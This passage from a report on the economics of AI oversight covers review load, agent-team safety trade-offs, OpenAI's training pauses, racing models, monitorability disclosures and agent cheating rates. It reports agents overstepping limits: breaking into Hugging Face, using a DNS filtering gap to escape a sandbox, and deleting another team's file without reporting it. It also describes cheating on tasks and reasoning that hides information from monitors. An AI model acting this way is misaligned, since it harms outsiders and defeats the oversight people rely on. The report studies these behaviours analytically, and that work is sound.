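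The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Among similar changes by the same author, people took about 20% longer to get the AI-written ones from first review to merge.

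Although human review was thinner, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had never caught much, or the automated reviewers caught the same bugs. The study can't separate these explanations. A count of reversals also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet and what reviewers used to learn by reading the code, so a manager who looked only at output and reversals would see no loss.

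Similar pressure on human reviewers appears elsewhere. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. For changes with such a trace, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30%.

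### Who checks the whole system

When each reviewer checks only one part of a product, they can all approve it even though it fails as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient.

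Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much of each to give up. Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable the model is.

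The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and authorized to change any file. The specification was a document the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable arrangement, while using either alone had uneven results. Group chat was less dependable than it appears from its averages. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but slightly lowered the score of another model, Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help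 either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

Agents in ordinary teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and when they saw patients going untreated, they fixed the problem less often. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. Adding a safety lead restored the testing. The specification, which did not restore it, seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious.

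Safety gains in this study lowered the business score because the two goals conflicted by design. On the study's business scale, where $500 per patient scores 1 and $4,000 scores 0, a program that meets the business goal scores at least 0.86, while the perfect program above would score 0.73. The experiment therefore can't show how a safety lead affects work where safety and quality go together. A lead who insists on running the finished program would probably also find ordinary bugs that a customer would pay to avoid.

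### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet. It then decided one by one which jobs could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

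The next pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI reports that its monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it within another three. The company stopped that training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and announced the wider pause on 25 September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to pause again.

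OpenAI had written a *safety case* (a structured argument about risks, backed by evidence) for this training. The case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The network restrictions failed, but the monitoring worked. Writing down both assumptions made it easier to see which one was wrong.

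A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI has also built a central halt system, which its *Control Room* describes. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and it can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so an agent can't escape a halt by crashing it, but a fault could interrupt research unnecessarily. Faster detection would save more time than a faster halt, because in September up to 18 minutes passed before staff received the alarm, and they still had to decide what to do.

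### Which checks find faults that customers would notice

OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Of its new measures, these reviews are the most likely to improve the product, because employees run into many of the same problems as customers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not covered when staff tried it. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access. Customers who leave an agent running overnight would want the same testing, monitoring and control.

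A safety case overlaps less with what customers want. Customers would care if an agent told to work offline looked for a way around the restriction, because it might ignore their instructions too. OpenAI is replacing the September run with a new one that includes more training against such behaviour. But the gap in the DNS filter was in OpenAI's research network, where customers would not have encountered it, and ChatGPT kept working throughout the pause. Closing the gap mainly protects outsiders whose systems an escaped agent might attack.

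The halt system acts only after a monitor or a person has found a defect, so it finds none itself. A pause helps find defects only if the company uses the time to look for them, as OpenAI did in September when it had testers attack the repaired system before restarting.

### An estimate of what a delay costs

OpenAI gave no total for the money and time its stricter security took. A rough estimate is possible, but every figure in it except the length of the delay is invented.

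Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $100 million a week until a rival releases a better one, six weeks after the planned launch. The rival's release date is fixed, so each week of delay loses $100 million. A two-week delay, the length of the training pause that OpenAI announced in August, would lose $200 million, or a third of the extra earnings. If the rival's release were six months after the planned launch, the same delay would lose only 8% of them. Quick replacement therefore makes a short pause take up much more of the time a model has to earn back its cost, even though each day of delay loses the same amount.

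If the pause also left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, at $2 an hour each, it would cost the developer another $67 million, for a total of $267 million. To justify that cost, the pause would have to lower the developer's chance of a $2 billion loss by about 13 percentage points.

The true figure could be much lower. A developer can use the chips for other work, and a pause in training may not delay the release by as many days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay to Astra on 7 August, and OpenAI released the model 27 days later, but the original release date was never clear. The figure could also be higher, because a pause can delay later models. If each is also released two weeks late, the developer loses another $200 million per model until it catches up.

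The estimate also assumes that the rival keeps working. After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the rival stopped for the same two weeks, its better model would also arrive two weeks later. The first developer would keep its six-week lead, and most of the $200 million would arrive late instead of being lost.

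## How competition decides which measures are adopted

When a safety measure gives a developer little in return, how much the developer loses by adopting it depends on what its competitors do, as with a pause. A whole industry can therefore go without a measure that every company in it would like to see adopted.

### Two developers and one costly measure

Suppose two developers each decide whether to run an expensive monitor on their agents (the figures are invented). If both run it, each earns 10. If only one skips it, that developer earns 12 because its product is cheaper and faster, and the other earns 5. If both skip it, neither has an advantage and accidents drive away some customers, so each earns 7.

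| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 12 |
| A skips | A earns 12, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B adopts the monitor, A earns 12 by skipping it and 10 by adopting it. If B skips it, A earns 7 by skipping it and 5 by adopting it. Skipping is better by 2 in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore skip the monitor and earn 7, though each would have earned 10 if both had adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither developer is reckless or wrong about the danger.

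A penalty of more than 2 for skipping the monitor makes adopting it the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 3, the developer earns 9 by skipping and 10 by adopting if the rival adopts, and 4 by skipping and 5 by adopting if the rival skips. A private gain of more than 2 from adopting has the same effect. If the monitor also caught bugs worth 3 to the developer, adopting would earn 13 rather than 12 if the rival adopts, and 8 rather than 7 if the rival skips.

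A penalty works only if somebody can detect that a developer skipped the measure, whereas a private gain needs no enforcement. But the gain has to exceed 2, so both developers would skip a monitor that caught bugs worth 1.9, even though that is a substantial private benefit. The gain also has to stay above 2, and step-level rewards lost their private gain when a cheaper training method overtook them.

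### When each developer can respond

Developers release one model after another, so each can react to what the other did last time. Suppose each runs the monitor for as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other skips. A developer that skips gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in every later one, because both then earn 7 instead of 10. If earnings in the next round are worth δ times earnings now, keeping the monitor pays when

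2 ≤ 3δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.4. Developers that care even moderately about the future can keep the measure going without any penalty.

Mutual restraint requires companies to notice when a rival skips a measure. If that takes two rounds, the skipper collects the extra 2 twice, and δ must be at least 0.63 for restraint to hold. Anyone can check whether a chatbot still refuses questions about weapons by asking it some, but outsiders can't see whether a company still monitors its internal agents. Restraint is therefore least likely for the measures that matter most inside a laboratory.

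*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a firm that gets too far ahead of that knowledge exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, without any government telling them to. In between, either pattern can persist. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities for longer, and easier if safety knowledge improves faster.

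People playing a race game responded more to their opponent than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe option about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also encouraged it.

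The researchers found these patterns only after their planned hypotheses failed, and the players weren't running companies. But if executives behave similarly, publishing which developers have adopted a measure might encourage adoption more than another warning about the risk would.

### Why developers underuse profitable measures

In the adoption game, a developer can only adopt a measure or reject it, but in practice a developer usually also decides how much of it to use. For example, a developer can choose how many hours its staff spend attacking its own model to find faults. Suppose that spending x on this work brings a benefit of 4√x to the developer and another 4√x to everyone else. Because of the square root, each additional unit of spending adds less benefit than the one before.

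The developer wants to maximize 4√x − x. An extra unit of spending returns 2 ÷ √x, which falls to 1, the cost of that unit, at x = 4. If everyone's benefit is counted, the quantity to maximize is 8√x − x. An extra unit then returns 4 ÷ √x, which falls to 1 at x = 16.

| Spending | Developer's gain after costs | Others' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
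| 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A developer that spends less than 16 on testing is better off than one that does no testing, so the measure has a negative alignment tax. The developer still stops at 4, because each further unit costs more than it returns. A negative tax is therefore enough to make a developer adopt a measure, but not to make it spend enough on it. Similarly, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not the evaluations.

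If someone else paid half the cost, the developer would want the largest value of 4√x − x/2, and would choose 16 by itself.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers give up when only the first to finish gets the prize. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. With probability s the AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams. Otherwise it causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

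Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which it does one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n).

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. A large μ makes teams safer because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains them little.

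Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

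More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous in every row. Ignorance makes it safer, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities undermine restraint, but the models differ in timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how hard they have to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so they can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up. AI companies are more like these firms. Even in a single contest, according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart and more if they discover that they are close.

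Other assumptions fit AI companies badly too. The model has a single winner, but several companies sell leading AI systems at the same time, and coming second is still profitable. In the model, only the winner's finished AI can cause a disaster, while the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. The model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, but outsiders can bear much of the loss a real developer causes. Most important for oversight, the model assumes that safety always slows a team down, which fairly describes a pause but not tests that a coding agent runs on its own work.

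Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, drop that last assumption. A developer divides its computing between safety and performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

odds = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ.

Here A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ is the safety tax. If θ is high, a better-performing system is much harder to make safe. If θ is zero or negative, performance and safety don't conflict. Jensen and colleagues suggest this could happen where the market rewards only safe products, since few people would buy a self-driving car that drove well but crashed often.

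In the model, performance also grows with computing. Suppose α is 0.5 and performance grows with the square root of the computing spent on it. If computing gets cheaper and a developer uses four times as much for both safety and performance, performance doubles and so does the numerator of the formula. The odds of avoiding disaster then double at θ = 0, stay the same at θ = 1 and halve at θ = 2. A developer that always spent the same share of its computing on safety could therefore become steadily more dangerous.

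### When safer technology leads to more risk

Making safety cheaper may fail as a remedy because developers may use the improvement to take on more ambitious projects. Economists call this *risk compensation*. Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled it for AI, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model.

Suppose a careful developer will release a model only if the chance of a serious accident is at most 2%. It has a modest model with a risk of 2% and a more powerful one with a risk of 4%, so it releases the modest one. Then researchers find a technique that halves both risks. The developer can now release the powerful model at 2%. If it does, its customers get a better product, but the public faces the same risk as before.

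A careless developer would have released the powerful AI model from the start. If it can't build anything stronger, the new technique cuts its risk from 4% to 2%. In the theoretical model, small safety improvements therefore help most with developers that don't care about safety, because these developers are already going as fast as they can. With somewhat careful developers, only large improvements are sure to help. Total risk even rises in a few versions of the theoretical model, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind that result too restrictive to apply often in practice.

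The model assumes that developers know how much risk comes with each level of performance, but they often find out afterwards, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped. A developer that can't measure its risk can't adjust it precisely to 2%, although it can still take more risks because a new safeguard makes it feel safer.

More recent work suggests that competition cancels part of a safety gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during a period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each laboratory uses half of its computing to make models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept that share the same, the chance would fall to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share to 61%, so the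 chance would fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements in safety research that Gan tried, this response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

Gan's model also separates two reasons for racing. It measures danger as a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period. Under a rule that bound all three laboratories, they would accept a month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, just enough to make up for getting their profits later. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of 0.083. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 because a delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize.

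A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe far less than a common rule would. If one laboratory slowed down as much as the rule requires, its rivals would reduce the share they devote to capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule bound every laboratory.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 75% starting danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories use half of their computing for capability. Gan then set the strength of the prize to produce that behaviour. The calculation can't show that real companies race for this reason. It also leaves out income from customers during the race, the source of most private benefits of oversight. With a starting danger of 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains less than half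 of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removed the causes.

### A tax that changes with capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a safety tax that varies with how powerful a technology is. At each level of capability, the tax is the investment in safety needed to keep the risk acceptable, divided by the investment in capability.

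Some safety problems stay solved. For example, fire-resistant materials still work in much larger buildings. Other problems return in new forms, as in computer security, where every new system gives attackers something else to try. Most technologies have both kinds. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm, peak while researchers are still learning how to make the technology safe, and then settle at the long-run cost of applying what they learned.

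Some methods of overseeing AI have become more practical, while others have become less effective. Anthropic's weapons classifiers became much cheaper to run within a year, as one would expect once engineers have mostly solved a problem. Reading a model's reasoning became less informative with GPT-6 Astra, so developers have to keep finding new ways to monitor models.

The height of the peak probably matters most for competition. Developers could easily agree to spend 0.1% of their capability budget on safety, but Cotton-Barratt thinks they would need very serious coordination if safety needed a thousand times as much as capability. A sudden peak would also be harder to handle than a gradual one, because developers would have to agree on large sacrifices quickly.

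*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues that the safety tax peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to gain enough power to threaten humanity. By the time systems are far more capable than people, their predecessors will probably have worked out how to make them safe. In between, AI might automate capability research before safety research, partly because success in capability research is easier to measure. That would raise the tax, while automating safety research faster would lower it.

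Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about this timing, and a company can't look up its position on the curve. The analysis concerns threats to humanity's survival, so a low tax for present systems doesn't mean that they need little oversight to prevent break-ins or fraud. The curve also doesn't show which developers will accept the tax. A developer at the peak still faces the adoption game, but it may need a penalty or a private gain far above 2 before it adopts the oversight.

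### The case for seeking negative taxes

If developers reliably adopt whatever helps them compete, safety researchers could look for safety techniques that give developers a competitive advantage. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argues for this. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed the method to make models behave better, and the leading companies adopted it because they couldn't sell a competitive chatbot without it. In the adoption game, such a technique has a private gain above 2. It needs no inspectors, and it can spread to countries with no AI law.

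AE Studio lists ten more techniques, including using a small model to correct a larger one's answers and averaging a model's parameters from before and after training on human feedback to preserve its original abilities. But four of the ten mainly help models solve more mathematics, common-sense or planning problems. By Ren and colleagues' standard, higher scores on such problems count only as progress in capability unless someone also measures a separate gain in safety.

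Critics object that a safety technique that makes models more capable also brings dangerous abilities closer, whatever its inventors intended. Supporters reply that companies are already pursuing capability as fast as they can, so the technique should be compared with the one they would have adopted instead. That is a good reply when the safer technique replaces another one, but if a developer uses both, it gets the capability of both, and the objection still applies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds a related problem with setting a laboratory's safety budget in advance. In the scenarios tested, committing to fixed shares of computing has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

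Another objection is that the market would have found a profitable technique anyway. Ren and colleagues argue similarly that if a safety property closely follows general capability, it will probably improve as models do, so researchers should work on properties that more computing won't deliver. But as the underuse calculation shows, a company that pays for research gets only part of the benefit, because rivals copy the result, so it stops funding the research too early. An outsider can therefore add most where a technique will take years to become profitable. Where the gain is large and immediate, the critics are probably right that a company would have found the technique within a few months.

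The most damaging objection is that developers can adopt a technique and then remove the parts that protect outsiders. Suppose researchers build an agent that checks, before each action, whether the action will work, what it will cost and whether it will hurt anyone. A developer can keep the checks on success and cost, which make the agent more useful, and drop the check for harm, which makes it slightly slower. The harm check had a positive tax even though the technique as a whole had a negative one. The same can happen with human feedback if a company asks its raters to reward only helpfulness.

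One answer is to look for techniques in which the same component improves both oversight and performance, so that a developer can't remove one benefit and keep the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers the chain of thought as an example, although Astra has since shown that it can provide one benefit without the other, even if nobody intended this. The paper's more durable advice is to measure the trade-off in conditions close to real use. A developer, or a customer with enough influence, would have to repeat the measurement whenever the technique changed.

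It is worth looking for safety measures that also improve the product, as long as somebody keeps checking the safety benefit separately. This approach offers much less for a pause or a weapons classifier, which are designed mainly to benefit people other than the developer.

### Changing incentives without a mandate

The missing 2 can come from several sources. If customers would pay 1.2 more for a monitored agent and an insurer would charge 0.9 less, the private gain is 2.1, which is enough for both developers to adopt the monitor.

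Customers are the most direct source of such gains, but they reward only what they can see. A hospital can check whether an assistant cites its sources, but can't easily check whether the developer monitors models in training. Large buyers can ask for evidence in their contracts. AE Studio proposes that governments give preference to firms that use the best alignment methods or openly test new ones. It also proposes grants and credits for computing, but credits could backfire. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a modest subsidy to one competitor can lower overall safety by drawing it further into the race, and only a subsidy large enough to put that competitor far ahead reliably raises safety.

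Subsidies can also go to safety spending itself. In the underuse calculation, paying half the cost raised testing from 4 to 16. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) presents two legal scholars' argument that tax policy could provide such subsidies, since investment in safety is tiny compared with investment in capability. The tax authority would have to distinguish safety spending from ordinary product development, which would be difficult because many of the measures that developers already want are both.

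A developer can also give up less by applying a measure selectively. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe agents only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which are fewer than 1% of the total. If such an agent costs ten times as much to run and handles 1% of tasks, total costs rise by 9%, compared with 900% if it handles every task. But the developer has to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. If it also selects harmless tasks that make up another 4% of the total, costs rise by 45%. Any dangerous task it misses gets no extra protection.

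A developer that fears falling behind can divert computing power to safety from customer services instead of from research. In Gan's allocation model, a developer that cut its customer services by 11.5% over the critical period, mostly early on, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without slowing its research. However, the model includes only one developer, so customers have no rival to switch to.

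Liability makes a developer count losses that would otherwise fall on others. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they bore some of society's losses as well as their own. In Gan's race model, making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, instead of a third of it, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, even if the commercial prize remained. Courts can produce this effect only for harms that a company survives and can pay for. Liability gives a developer worth $10 billion no more reason to avoid causing a $100 billion loss than a $10 billion one, since the developer can't pay more than it has.

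Insurance can make the risk of a rare loss show up in an ordinary budget. In the earlier example, the monitor cost $20,000 a day and saved $40,000 a day on average, but in most years a manager would see only the cost. An insurer that covered the whole loss could charge up to $40,000 a day less if the developer kept the monitor running, so the manager would see a saving of up to twice the monitor's cost. This works only if the developer is liable for outsiders' losses, because otherwise it has no reason to insure against them. The insurer also needs enough past incidents to estimate the odds, and there are none for the worst accidents.

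Staff can see measures that customers and insurers can't. Researchers know whether their company monitors its training runs and whether anyone reads the alerts. They are also expensive to replace, so a company that expects some of them to resign if it drops a safeguard has an incentive to keep it, even if nobody outside would notice. But staff who own shares also gain when the company releases a model early, and those who resign over a safeguard may have signed agreements that stop them from telling anyone why.

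## What developers have adopted without a legal duty

In the adoption game, developers adopt oversight that earns them more than it costs and skip the rest, unless something changes the payoffs. Actual developers have mostly behaved this way so far. The private returns in the table are rough judgments because developers don't publish the figures.

| Measure | Likely private return | Who has adopted it | How fully |
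|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding code that passes tests | High, because the product works better | Most developers of reasoning models | Fully |
| Answering from sources | High for search, low for accurate citations | OpenAI and makers of legal research tools, among others | Search fully, citation checks weakly |
| Monitoring the company's own agents | Avoids rare but large losses | OpenAI | Most coding agents before July 2026, hacking evaluations only afterwards |
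| Blocking help with weapons | Slightly negative, now that classifiers are cheap | Anthropic and some others | In use on the relevant models |
| Publishing how monitorable models are | Small, and bad results attract criticism | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | One indicator of five in full |
| Showing outsiders the raw reasoning | Negative, because rivals could train on it | Developers in a pilot run by METR | Chosen evaluators, on agreed terms |
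| Hiring an outside auditor | Uncertain | Promised by six companies | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Pausing when safeguards fall short | Strongly negative if rivals continue | OpenAI, after incidents | Case by case; Anthropic dropped its promise to do so |

### Disclosing monitorability

Publishing measurements of monitorability costs a developer little, but the results can embarrass it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. They were updating an audit that Davies and Guest had written for a July workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. From 21 candidates, they chose five things for a developer to report:

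- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- how faithfully the reasoning reflects what the model computed
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better the monitor does when it can read the reasoning

All three companies got the same marks, "partial" on the first four indicators and "full" on the last. A partial mark usually means the company tested only one domain or method, published the result in a research paper instead of the document released with the model, or gave only a summary. For instance, a model's reasoning can be unfaithful because the model invents a justification afterwards, writes text that helps its computation without describing it, or hides information in its choice of words. No single test catches all three, and none of the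 companies reports a set of tests that does.

The companies also measure the same things differently, so their results are hard to compare. That weakens the main benefit of disclosure when developers are competing. Davies and Bearman argue that each developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for readable reasoning without some assurance that its competitors are doing the same. If two companies publish scores from different tests, neither can tell whether the other has cut back on readability.

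Developers get a full mark for disclosure, whatever the result. OpenAI got one for Astra, which it reported was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The report attracted heavy scrutiny, and Davies and Bearman conclude from the release that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. But most of the scrutiny came after OpenAI had published its figures and released the model, so it could only affect later decisions. OpenAI's next few models will be a better test of reputational pressure.

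Of the five indicators, outside access has the most serious drawbacks for a developer. Rivals could use raw reasoning to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend access only for qualified evaluators, governments and researchers. Developers already allow this on a small scale by showing METR their internal models and raw chains of thought. Most other published results come from developers' own tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

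### Norms with exceptions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed four norms in its January 2026 *Issue Brief*. The Forum asks developers to create and publish monitorability evaluations, and to treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. It also asks them, "all else equal", to avoid training the chain of thought to look nice and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems. The last norm applies until researchers can learn as much by inspecting a model's internal workings.

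All else is rarely equal when developers are racing each other, and a developer that gains an advantage by skipping a measure can do so without breaking an "all else equal" norm. The norm on monitorability as a safety feature goes further, because the brief suggests that a developer might turn down a slight gain in capability that would make a model's reasoning much less legible. However, the brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. This exception could serve safety, since future research might show that process supervision makes models safer even though it degrades monitorability. But it also covers commercial reasons, and the brief doesn't say who decides when it applies.

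Eight months later, the reported use of recurrent depth in Astra tested the norm on architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, which they expected rivals to follow and extend. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability". The Next Web (2026) points out that people on both sides of the dispute had co-written the 2025 position paper on monitorability. They agreed that readable reasoning was worth protecting but had no common rule for how much of it a company could give up.

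OpenAI's own rule has the same gap. As The Stack quotes it, the company will "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but Gizmodo notes that OpenAI didn't explain how it might define the limit. The company already publishes monitorability scores, so it could have set the limit as a score, such as 0.6 on a given set of tests (an invented figure). Without a number, OpenAI can choose the limit after seeing how good its next model is, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has crossed the limit.

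### Why some agents cheat so much more than others

Agents differ widely in how often they cheat, even though customers dislike cheating and developers should need no outside pressure to fix it. The differences appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results for the worst models.

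| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact position means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance.

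One likely reason is that customers often can't see the cheating. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The customer who gave the order would see that the space was free, while the other team lost a file it needed. A developer gets few complaints about a fault like that until somebody measures it.

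Developers may also have started work on the problem at different times. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Google comparison is weaker because those models may also differ in size and price. Companies also seem to have worked on different faults. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers planted in material an agent reads.

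Another comparison also fits the simple prediction poorly. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with biological weapons, a fault that ordinary customers hardly notice. Among three models released in November, the rates were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Their cheating rates were 0.8%, 1.1% and 8.0%. Cheating, which customers dislike, therefore varied by a factor of ten, while the rate of help with biological weapons, where safeguards mainly benefit the public, varied by a factor of about two. Three models from two developers are too few to show a pattern, but they do show that a private return doesn't guarantee the same result at every company.

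These rates don't show which oversight measures a developer adopted. A low rate could come from better monitoring, from fewer faulty training tasks, or from a model that recognises when it is being tested. The rates also depend on how evaluators count. The UK AI Security Institute detects cheating with a model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but sells private ones to developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

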